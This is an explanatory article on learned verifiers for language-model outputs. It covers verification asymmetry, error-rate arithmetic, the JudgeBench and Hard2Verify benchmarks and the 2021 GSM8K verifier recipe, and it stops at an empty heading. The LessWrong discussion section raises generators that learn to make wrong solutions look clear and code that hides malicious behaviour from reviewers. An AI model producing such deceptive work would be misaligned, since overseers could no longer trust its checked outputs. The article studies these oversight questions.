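# Small learned verifiers: can a model check work it could not produce?

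## What a learned verifier does and how its usefulness is measured

A learned verifier is a model trained to judge whether a solution written by another model, called the generator, is correct. It reads the problem and one candidate solution and returns a verdict, without seeing a reference answer. An answer key or a set of unit tests can do the same job mechanically, but someone has to write it first, and most problems people give to language models don't have one.

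The hope behind the method is that checking is easier than solving. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but easy to multiply proposed factors and see whether they give that number. This property is called verification asymmetry. If enough tasks have it, a verifier could be much smaller than the generator it checks, and perhaps a different kind of model.

The current method goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Most verifiers since then take one of two forms. A discriminative verifier outputs a score after a single pass over the text, while a generative verifier writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) catalogues about forty approaches, most of them in one of these two forms.

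### What a verdict is for

The simplest use of a verdict is to choose between solutions. A language model that samples its output gives different answers on different attempts, so an operator can draw N solutions from the generator and return the one the verifier scores highest, a method called best-of-N. A verdict can also serve as a training reward, which pushes the generator towards solutions the verifier accepts. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to do this, which is to sample many solutions, discard those that score below a threshold, and fine-tune the generator on the rest.

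A verifier that works well in training may work badly as a tool for programmers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained for its coding agent Codex. During training, they want checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, and they tolerate false alarms. In the reviewer that programmers see, they accept missing some real bugs to keep false alarms rare, because people stop using a tool that raises too many.

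Size matters first because larger models need more compute. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses the estimate that a model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token (a word or fragment of a word) it writes. The compute needed for a written check therefore grows with the model's size multiplied by the length of what it writes, and best-of-N requires N such checks.

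Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared the computation used by discriminative and generative verifiers on AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter generator wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Scoring all 32 with a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier took 2% of the computation the generator used. A 32-billion-parameter generative verifier used over 50% more than the generator, and nearly 76 times as much as the discriminative verifier. The difference in parameters accounts for a factor of about 21, and most of the rest comes from the long argument that the generative verifier writes about each solution.

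Computation used to check answers can't be used to generate more of them. Singhi and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model both to generate answers and to verify them. They found that selection by written verification needed up to eight times the computation to match a majority vote, which returns the most common answer without using a verifier.

Verifier size also matters for oversight. Developers can ask a stronger model to grade a weaker one, but Song and colleagues point out that no stronger model is available to grade one at the frontier of current capabilities. Trębacz and colleagues observe that coding systems already produce more code than people can thoroughly inspect. The remaining option is a checker no stronger than the model it checks. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that OpenAI has tried this, training a stronger GPT-4 model to write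 solutions that a much weaker GPT-4 model could check.

Using a verifier built differently from the generator might matter because similar models may make the same mistakes. A verifier trained on the same data as the generator may miss a plausible error for the same reason the generator made it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) illustrates how much errors can overlap. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A ninth judge of the same sort would probably accept many of them too, but a verifier with a different architecture or training data might not.

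### The measures

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect solutions it rejects. The false positive rate, the share of incorrect solutions it accepts, is one minus the TNR. Some papers report balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, which does not depend on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions in the test.

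When a verifier outputs a score, its TPR and TNR depend on the threshold for accepting a solution. A stricter threshold raises the TNR but lowers the TPR. The AUC (area under the curve) does not require a threshold. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a random correct solution scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

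An AUC can overstate a verifier's usefulness, though. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-repair tasks, Iyengar found an AUC of 0.79 with all tasks pooled and 0.75 within single tasks. The scores partly tracked how easy each task was, which does not help in choosing between two solutions to the same task.

When a verifier picks one of K sampled solutions, its accuracy can't exceed Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of the K solutions is correct. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the generation-verification gap as Pass@K minus the verifier's accuracy. This gap can be very large. Iyengar reports that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct sampled repeatedly on MATH problems, the share with at least one correct solution reached 98%, while the accuracy of a majority vote over the same samples levelled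 off near 43%.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the generator's accuracy. It measures how much a user gains by keeping only the solutions the verifier accepts.

### One verifier, two generators

Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8, and the generator is right 40% of the time. Of 100 solutions, 40 are correct and the verifier accepts 36 of them. The other 60 are wrong and it accepts 12. So 36 of the 48 accepted solutions are correct, or 75%, and the verifier gain is 35 points. If the generator is right only 10% of the time, the same verifier accepts 9 correct solutions and 18 wrong ones, so about 33% of the accepted solutions are correct and the gain is about 23 points.

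| Per 100 solutions | Generator right 40% of the time | Generator right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 36 | 9 |
| Wrong and accepted | 12 | 18 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 75% | 33% |
| Verifier gain | 35 points | 23 points |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 84% | 81% |

Writing p for the generator's accuracy and FPR for the false positive rate, the general formula is

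$$\text{share correct among accepted} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}$$

Accuracy alone does not measure how useful a verifier is. The verifier's accuracy is nearly the same in both columns, yet two of every three solutions it accepts from the weaker generator are wrong. A verifier that rejected everything would be useless, but it would judge about 90% of the weaker generator's solutions correctly, more than this verifier's 81%.

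The gain also shrinks when the generator is already usually right, because there is little left to improve. With a generator that is right 90% of the time, 98% of accepted solutions are correct, a gain of only 8 points.

For the weak generator, nearly all the possible improvement comes from lowering the false positive rate. Raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1 increases the share of accepted solutions that are correct only from 33% to 36%. Reaching 75% would require raising the TNR from 0.8 to about 0.97.

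Drawing more samples does not get around this. Iyengar works out what happens when a system submits a random accepted candidate and fails if the verifier accepts none. With s for the share of solutions that the verifier accepts, the probability of a correct submission after N samples is

$$S_N = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)$$

For the 40% generator, s is 0.48. One sample gives 36%, which is worse than having no verifier, because the verifier rejects some correct solutions. Eight samples give just under 75%, which is the limit for any number of samples. Best-of-N picks the top-scoring solution, so its limit depends instead on the share of the very highest-scoring solutions that are correct. That share can be above or below the average for accepted solutions.

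The arithmetic doesn't account for differences in difficulty between problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem in Iyengar's sample 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, its Pass@10 would be 96%. The solve rates measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

It also holds the verifier's rates fixed while the generator changes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters along with GPT-4o, and found that verifiers miss more of the errors that stronger generators make. With strong generators, replacing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier with GPT-4o brought little improvement. A TNR measured on one generator's mistakes is therefore a poor guide to the TNR on another's.

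In the same example, suppose the operator runs the verifier three times on each solution from the 40% generator and takes the majority verdict. If the three runs err independently, the majority accepts 97% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and the share correct among accepted solutions rises from 75% to 86%. If every run makes the same mistakes on the same solutions, the share stays at 75%. Iyengar shows that a majority vote lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, and found that language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

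### One term with several meanings

Authors use "generation-verification gap" for different quantities, two of which move in opposite directions as the verifier improves. Song and colleagues use it for the improvement in accuracy from filtering, which is close to verifier gain, so a larger gap is better. For Saad-Falcon and colleagues, a large gap means that correct solutions are going unused. In the worked example with the 40% generator and eight samples, the gap is 35 points in Song's sense and about 24 in Saad-Falcon's. A perfect verifier would raise the first to 60 and bring the second close to zero.

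*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) uses the term for a property of the task, namely that scoring solutions takes a simpler function than producing them, so the scoring function may take fewer examples to learn. The paper hypothesises that this is why training a reward model first, and then training the generator against it, can work better than training the generator directly on the same data. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compare a model's ability to recognise a fact with its ability to recall it, and distinguish such factual gaps from computational ones (as in factoring) and aesthetic ones (as in telling good prose from bad). Below, the term always means Pass@K minus the accuracy after selection.

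### Fewer parameters, less computation, less ability

The claim that a small model can check a large one could mean that the verifier has fewer parameters than the generator, that it uses less computation to check a solution than the generator used to produce it, or that it could not have solved the problem itself. A verifier can meet some of these conditions and not others.

A verifier's parameter count does not determine how much computation it uses. The compute-heavy generative verifier in the AIME comparison started from the generator model, so it had the same number of parameters, but it used half as much computation again. OpenAI's code reviewer also has the same underlying model as its generator, yet Trębacz and colleagues found that it recovered a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used. Their test included only bugs that people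 had already confirmed, so it does not count bugs that both the reviewer and people missed. A verifier can even use more computation than a generator with more parameters. By the 2P rule, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens about a solution uses more computation than the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the solution in 1,000.

Solving ability has to be measured separately. Zhou and colleagues do this by sampling 64 solutions from each verifier for every problem and counting how many are correct. Larger models tend to score higher, but a small model trained heavily in mathematics may well beat a larger general one, so parameter count is only a rough proxy for solving ability. A model can also lack the ability without being small. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts and found a period of training in which a model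 could verify a fact well above chance but almost never produce it. The generator and verifier were the same network at the same point in training.

It is hard to define what a discriminative verifier could solve itself. Montgomery and colleagues built theirs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out mathematical reasoning, replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a number. The resulting verifier cannot write solutions, but it started with whatever the original model had learned about solving problems. It is therefore more informative to compare the verifier with the original model. If the verifier reliably judges solutions to problems that the original model cannot solve, that is evidence that checking takes less ability than solving. If it succeeds only where the original model also succeeds, it shows only that checking can take little compute, which is still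 useful.

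## Whether checking a solution needs the ability to produce one

A verifier has no answer key, so it must judge a solution in one of two ways. One is to check the solution's steps, as a teacher can confirm that each line of a proof follows from the last even if the teacher could never have found the proof. The other is to work out its own answer and accept the candidate if the two agree.

A verifier may be able to judge a solution to a problem it can't solve by checking the solution's parts, but not by comparing the solution's answer with its own, because its own answer would be wrong. A small verifier's prospects therefore depend on which method it uses, and that depends largely on whether the solution contains any parts to check.

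### Solutions that contain their own proof

The standard example of a solution with checkable parts is the Hamiltonian cycle. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of them joined by lines (edges), and a Hamiltonian cycle is a tour along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once and ends where it began. Checking a proposed tour of ten vertices means confirming that each vertex appears once and looking up ten edges. Finding a tour is harder, because there are 181,440 possible tours of ten vertices and about 4 × 10³⁰ of thirty. Some methods are faster than trying every tour, but nobody knows one that stays fast on every large graph.

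Computer scientists call a short piece of evidence like the tour a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that NP contains questions that no computer can answer quickly without the certificate, though nobody has proved it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but recovering the factors from the product is practically impossible. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, includes Sudoku among his examples, since a person can check a completed grid more easily than solve the puzzle.

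None of this guarantees that a neural network can learn the check without also learning the search. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, took up that question for a kind of verifier in which the two abilities seem hard to separate. A reward model scores responses, and an explicit one computes the score with an extra output layer. An implicit reward model has no such layer. It derives the score from the probability that a language model gives to the response:

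$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is the problem, y the response, π the trained model, π_ref the same model before training, and β a constant. An implicit reward model scores a response highly if training has made the model more likely to write it. Razin and colleagues proved that such a model can still learn to give correct solutions higher scores without learning to write them. Other researchers had suggested that implicit reward models are at a disadvantage because they have to learn to write the solutions, but Razin and colleagues trace the disadvantage to an oversensitivity to wording.

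The proof constructs a suitable model from π_ref by multiplying the probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), where δ is any positive margin, and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling shifts all scores for a problem by the same amount, so every correct response scores exactly δ above every wrong one, and the ranking is perfect. But the total probability of writing a correct response grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If that factor is ten, a model that wrote a correct solution once in a billion attempts now does so at most ten times in a billion.

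This result shows that such a model can exist, but not whether training would produce one or whether a small network could represent it. The construction uses the set of correct responses to decide which probabilities to raise, so it presupposes the check that a verifier has to learn.

In the same paper, Razin and colleagues tested the first of these by training reward models from Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on 1,000 graphs of ten vertices. Each graph came with one ordering of the vertices that formed a Hamiltonian cycle and one that didn't, and the models were trained to score the cycle higher. On 200 new graphs, the explicit reward model ranked the pair correctly 98.0% of the time and the implicit one 99.3%. Asked to write a cycle for every graph, with one attempt each, the implicit model never produced a correct one, even for graphs it had trained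 on.

How much the accuracy shows depends on how hard the wrong answers are to detect. The paper's appendix describes them only as vertex orders that do not form a cycle, and mentions no step that makes them close to correct. Each graph contains one planted cycle, plus each of the 35 other possible edges with probability 0.2, which gives 17 of 45 possible edges on average. A random vertex order would therefore lack about six of the ten edges it needs. Against such answers, a model that checked only three of the ten edges, and guessed when all three were present, would rank about 97% of pairs correctly. With four edges it would reach about 99%. So if the wrong orders were random, the reported accuracies are compatible with a model that checks fewer than half of the edges. Wrong orders that lack only one edge would be a much harder test.

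The models failed in all 1,200 attempts to generate a solution, which puts their success rate below about 0.3%. However, training rewarded them only for ranking, and ten-vertex graphs are small enough for an ordinary program to try every tour, so a network trained to find cycles of this size might well succeed. The experiment still shows that a single network can rank solutions far above chance while being practically unable to write one. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues' models could recognise invented facts before they could recall them.

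### Claims that no short certificate supports

A Hamiltonian cycle is a convenient example because the cycle itself proves that the graph has one. Showing that a graph has no Hamiltonian cycle is much harder, because nobody knows a form of evidence that is short and quick to check for every such graph.

Software has the same imbalance. An input that crashes a program is a certificate that the program has a bug, since anyone can run it and see the crash, but no single input shows that the program has no bugs. A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, and a computer can check the proof quickly, but someone has to write both the specification and the proof. One of Wei's examples is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build and which an outsider can quickly see is working. The outsider can quickly check whether the pages load, but not whether an attacker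 could break in.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. According to the post, people get the idea that checking is easy from problems in NP, which is by definition the class where checking is easy. As a counterexample, it points out that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but deciding whether an arbitrary program stops is impossible in general, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

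Several commenters say the comparison is lopsided because the generator can pick an easy program, while the verifier has to handle any program. Someone who asked for a program that stops, and received one whose behaviour nobody could predict, could send it back and ask for a clearer one. Another commenter points out that the generator in the example gives no reason to believe its program stops. If the generator had to attach a proof, the verifier would only have to check that proof, and could return any proof that was too hard to follow.

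Another example from the thread shows how much the attachment matters. Multiplying two primes is an easy way to make a number with exactly two prime factors. Someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has this property, but the check is easy if the two primes are attached. In this example, checking is harder than generating only because the generator left out the primes it used.

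The author argues that sending back unclear work protects against honest mistakes but much less against an adversary, who will look for solutions that seem clear but aren't. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error. Writing secure software is also easier than verifying that someone else's is secure, because the verifier has to rule out every possible attack.

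The main reply is that a verifier can have help, and confirming a vulnerability that somebody has pointed out is usually easy even if finding it is hard. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding bugs in a large codebase, but can judge each possible bug with much less effort if a second model points it out. A commenter on the LessWrong post mentions a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and reports that the tricks are easy to recognise once explained. The post's author doubts that this shows much, since people would mostly fail to notice the examples that fooled them. Another commenter notes that finding and fixing bugs one at a time never establishes that none are left, which looks like the harder problem.

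Much of this disagreement depends on how the verdict is used. In best-of-N, rejecting a solution does little harm because there are other candidates. In the earlier example with the 40% generator, the chance of submitting a correct solution levelled off at 75%. Suppose a stricter verifier accepts only solutions it can follow completely, so that its true positive rate drops from 0.9 to 0.3 and its false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.02. By the same formula, the limit rises to 91%, but getting near it takes more samples. Eight samples give only a 62% chance, and it takes 32 to reach 90%.

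A verifier that has to certify one particular program doesn't have this freedom, since it would reject most of its inputs if it rejected everything it couldn't follow. The calculation also assumes that clear-looking solutions are mostly right. That assumption would fail if a generator had learned to make wrong solutions look clear, which is the adversarial case the post's author has in mind.

### When the verifier solves the problem itself

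Some candidate answers have no parts to check. If the candidate is just the letter C, in answer to a multiple-choice question, a verifier can do little except work out the answer and compare. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, calculated how good a verifier could be if it did only this. They studied systems that improve an AI agent by rewriting its instructions and keeping a new version only if it scores better. The scoring normally needs an answer key, and they wanted to know when a general language model prompted to grade answers, usually called a judge, could replace the key.

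Suppose a question has k possible answers, one of them right. The judge works out its own answer independently of the candidate, and is right with probability c, which Chen and colleagues call its competence. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the k − 1 wrong answers. It accepts the candidate if the two answers match and rejects it otherwise.

The judge accepts a correct candidate when its own answer is also correct, so the true positive rate is c. It accepts a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake. The judge is wrong with probability 1 − c, and it then gives the same one of the k − 1 wrong answers with probability 1/(k − 1), so the false positive rate is (1 − c)/(k − 1).

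The AUC follows from these two rates. A correct candidate outscores a wrong one if the judge accepts the correct one and rejects the wrong one, and ties count half, which works out as

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

The judge does better than chance only if c is greater than 1/k, which is the accuracy of a random guess.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
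|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, right 50% of the time | 50% | 17% | 0.67 |
| Four options, right 25% of the time | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Free text, right 50% of the time | 50% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Right 50% of the time, same errors as the candidate | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

Free-text answers correspond to the limit of very large k. Two solvers that err independently will then almost never write the same wrong answer, so the judge accepts almost no wrong answers and its AUC approaches (1 + c)/2.

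In the last row, the errors are no longer independent. Chen and colleagues call the probability that the judge's own answer matches a candidate's wrong answer the collusion rate, ρ, though the term implies no intent. The AUC is then (1 + c − ρ)/2. When c and ρ are both 0.5, the judge is at chance even though it solves half the problems. This is the extreme case, in which every mistake the judge makes is also the candidate's mistake. Real judges probably fall between independence and this extreme, and the overlap Iyengar measured on MATH-500 suggests they can be far from independence.

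A verifier that only solves the problem and compares answers accepts a candidate when it matches the verifier's own answer, and rejects any correct answer the verifier didn't produce. It still has some use as a second opinion. With four options, a verifier that is right 50% of the time and a generator that is right 40% of the time, two thirds of the accepted answers are correct. But if the verifier is much weaker than the generator, its second opinion is too poor to be useful.

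### What Chen and colleagues measured

Chen and colleagues tested the model by having Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku judge answers that Haiku had written. For each task, they measured how often the judge solved the questions alone, used the formula to calculate the highest AUC it should be able to reach, and compared this with the AUC it did reach. The calculated figure is an upper limit because noise in the scores and overlapping errors can only lower the actual AUC.

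| Task | Judge | Solved alone | Limit on AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 27% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 57% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 63% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Sonnet | 63% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Haiku | 54% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Four of the five results are below the limit. That alone is weak support, because a judge that guessed at random would also be below it. The mathematics result is more informative, because Sonnet solved barely more than the 20% expected from guessing and its verdicts were nearly worthless, as the formula predicts for a score that low.

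The same thing happened with four open-weight judges from other developers. On the mathematics questions, they solved 8% to 21% and had AUCs between 0.31 and 0.57. On the factual questions, they solved 33% to 80% and had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.80. Differences in quality between judges don't fully explain this, because one judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, had an AUC of 0.76 on GPQA, where it solved 73% of the questions, and 0.31 on the mathematics, where it solved 8%. That 8% is a lower bound because the model reached its length limit before answering three quarters of the mathematics questions.

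A judge can solve more problems than a guesser would and still be no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, two of the open-weight judges solved 37% and 42% of the problems but had AUCs just below 0.5. Some of the mathematics AUCs are far below 0.5, which means that those judges tended to score wrong answers above right ones. In the model, this can happen only if the collusion rate (how often the judge shares the candidate's mistake) is higher than the competence (how often it finds the right answer).

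Haiku's result on GPQA is an exception, because it judged solutions better than its solving ability should allow. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the GPQA figures pool all the questions, which can inflate an AUC. On the factual questions, pooling raised Sonnet's AUC from 0.74 to 0.86. The second is that reading a candidate solution's reasoning helps the judge find the answer. To reach an AUC of 0.79 by solving and comparing, Haiku would have to solve 69% of the questions while grading, compared with 54% alone. If reading the solution makes that much difference, the judge is also using the solution's content, which is closer to checking its parts than to just solving and comparing.

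Competence is also easy to overestimate. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA was 84% excluding the questions where it ran out of room before answering, and 63% counting those as failures. Its accuracy was 55% on a similar but less widely circulated set of questions. A developer who put the 84% into the formula would expect an AUC of 0.89, but Chen and colleagues measured 0.74.

In a small pilot that followed, the judge decided which new instructions to keep. On the factual questions, a judge whose AUC was reliably above chance accepted no harmful changes but rejected 44% of the helpful ones. A judge whose AUC was not reliably above chance accepted a third of the harmful changes. The agent's final score was 0.83 with the better judge, 0.84 with the worse one, and 0.88 with random decisions. With only three runs of each, these differences are probably noise.

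Chen and colleagues apply the claim that judging requires solving only to questions with a single right answer, judged without a marking scheme or outside evidence. They say that a judge can do better where there is something easy to check, such as the units of a result, a boundary condition, or one step of a supplied proof. Their model therefore doesn't conflict with the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, which used a task where every edge is easy to check.

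### JudgeBench: judges that score about as well as they solve

Most real solutions, such as mathematical arguments and programs, fall between a bare letter and a tour of a graph. They have parts to check, but checking them takes judgement. Two benchmarks have compared producing such solutions with judging them, and their results seem to conflict at first.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading models of 2024 as judges. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. They then paired right answers with wrong ones to make 350 pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and scored a point only if its two verdicts together favoured the right answer. They also had four of the models try to solve the same questions.

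| Model | All questions: solving / judging | Mathematics: solving / judging | Coding: solving / judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% / 57% | 59% / 75% | 74% / 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% / 64% | 61% / 66% | 88% / 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% / 47% | 38% / 64% | 64% / 26% |

The fourth model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 58% of the problems and judged 57% of the pairs correctly. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge these pairs is highly correlated with its ability to solve the problems.

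The overall scores of 57% for judging and 55% for solving are close partly because guessing earns a higher score in judging. A judge that picked an answer at random but kept its choice when the order changed would score 50%, and one that guessed again each time would score about 25%. A solver that guessed would get almost no coding problems right. The two scores therefore don't represent equal ability.

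The procedure also favoured agreement between solving and judging, because the prompt in this comparison told the judges to write their own answer before analysing the candidates. That comes close to instructing them to solve and compare. GPT-4o still did better with this prompt than with a simpler one that asked only for a preference, where it scored 51%.

All four models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, but worse at judging code than at writing it. The samples are small, with 56 pairs in mathematics and 42 in coding, but the pattern is consistent across the models. Certificates could plausibly explain the difference. An error in a derivation is usually on a particular line, where a judge can find it without completing the derivation. A program is correct only if it gives the right output on every test, including unusual inputs, and no single line shows that it will.

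Tan and colleagues also tested small models trained specifically to score answers. One, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, got 62% of the pairs right, while the ordinary chat version of the same model got 41% as a prompted judge. The scoring exaggerates this improvement, because a model that scores each answer separately always gives the same verdict in either order. Even so, 62% is close to the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge. In coding, four of the five scoring models got exactly 50%, which is chance for them.

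Accuracy also depended on whether the judge had written the pairs itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 64% on pairs written by GPT-4o but 45% on its own. This may be partly because Claude made the same mistakes when judging as when writing, but other judges were also less accurate on Claude's pairs, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on them than on its own.

### Hard2Verify: step-by-step marking

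In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof instead of a short answer. Expert mathematicians then spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked wrong any step that relied on an earlier mistake or lacked proper justification, and passed 58% of the steps.

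Each of the three models then marked its own solutions. For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the solve rate, the share of steps the model had written correctly, with the verification rate, the share of steps on which its marking agreed with the experts'. The verification rate was higher on nearly all problems, so the researchers suggest that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the generators they check.

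That comparison sets a low bar, however. A model that marked every step as correct would agree with the experts only on the steps that were correct, so its verification rate would equal its solve rate without any checking. To score higher, it only has to flag more incorrect steps than correct ones. With 58% of steps correct, a verifier that accepted 98% of the correct steps and caught only 10% of the incorrect ones would have a verification rate of 61%, and would count as better at verifying than at solving.

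The same paper has stronger evidence that checking a solution doesn't require the ability to produce one. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout. If Claude could judge a solution only by solving the problem and comparing, that success rate would give it a balanced accuracy of about 53%. Its actual balanced accuracy was 78% when it judged whole solutions by all three models. Part of the difference could come from cues other than correctness. For example, Claude's own solutions had the most steps and were nearly all wrong, so a verifier that marked long solutions wrong would do better than chance. Still, the difference is large, and most of these problems have no final answer to compare.

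The two benchmarks' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In mathematics, JudgeBench's judges also did better than its solvers. The two are even overall because the set includes coding, where judges did worse, and a large share of multiple-choice knowledge questions, which often depend mostly on remembering a fact and may offer little reasoning to check. Hard2Verify contains only mathematics solutions written in steps, and its verifiers had to mark every step. Both sets of results fit the view that a model can judge work beyond its solving ability when the solution has steps it can check, but not much beyond that ability otherwise. Neither benchmark tests this directly. A direct test would show a model solutions to problems it never solves, with and without the reasoning, and measure whether its verdicts are better than chance only when the reasoning is included.

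Checkable steps are not enough by themselves, though. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers and found that the weaker ones accepted almost everything. Judging from its scores, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to mark mathematical steps scored 78 out of 100 at finding the first error on an older benchmark with easier problems, but 37 on this one. Verifiers that were better at solving hard problems tended to catch more errors, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that verifying may require some basic solving ability.

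Longer reasoning also improved checking, raising the score of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for marking steps from 60 to 71. A majority vote over as many as 16 shorter attempts made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues' explanation is that a verifier has to work through the steps in order, so several short attempts can't replace a longer one.

One of the errors they describe shows why a verifier might need to be able to solve part of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a proof that divided a problem into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open verifier, accepted the step, but the human experts rejected it. A verifier can confirm that every line of such a proof is true and still miss the omitted case. To notice the omission, it has to work out for itself which cases the proof needed to cover.

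## How a verifier is trained to recognise correct solutions

To train a verifier, developers need many solutions, each labelled correct or incorrect. The labels can come from an answer key, people, a program or another model. Much of what the verifier can later do depends on the source of its labels.

### The recipe of 2021

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used an answer key to label solutions as correct or incorrect. They had paid people to write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Using GPT-3 models of 6 and 175 billion parameters, they fine-tuned one model, the generator, on the 7,500 training problems. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the key. This gave 750,000 labelled solutions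 without anyone having to read one. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the labels. On new problems, they used best-of-N with 100 solutions.

Training stopped after two passes over the data (epochs) for the generator and one for the verifier. Training the generator longer kept improving its single best guess but made its 100 guesses more alike. This lowered its Pass@100, the share of problems for which at least one of the 100 guesses is correct, which is also the highest score any verifier choosing among them could reach.

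The verifier is a language model with one extra output, a score v that it gives after every token. Training pushes all of these scores towards the label c, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - c)^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

The first term is the mean squared error over the solution's T tokens. Cobbe and colleagues also tried cross-entropy, the more common loss for yes-or-no predictions, and it made almost no difference. The second term is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which trains the same network to predict the next token of a written solution.

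The verifier is trained to make its score after each token match the label of the finished solution, so an early score estimates how likely a solution that begins this way is to end correctly. Cobbe and colleagues compared this design with a verifier that gives one score at the end. The single-score verifier learned faster at first but soon overfitted, improving only on its training problems, and the token-by-token verifier overtook it. The researchers suggest that scoring every token pushes the network to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the right final answers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, removed most of the difference between the two verifiers.

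Keeping the language-modelling loss improved the verifier. Starting it from the generator instead of the original GPT-3 model helped slightly. Cobbe and colleagues think both changes helped because learning how solutions are usually written makes a network better at judging them. With few training problems, the verifier did not help, because it memorised their answers before it learned anything more general.

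With the full training set, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each solved slightly more problems than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain from using a verifier to a 30-fold increase in model size. But by the 2P rule, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution of the same length with the large model.

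### Right answers from wrong reasoning

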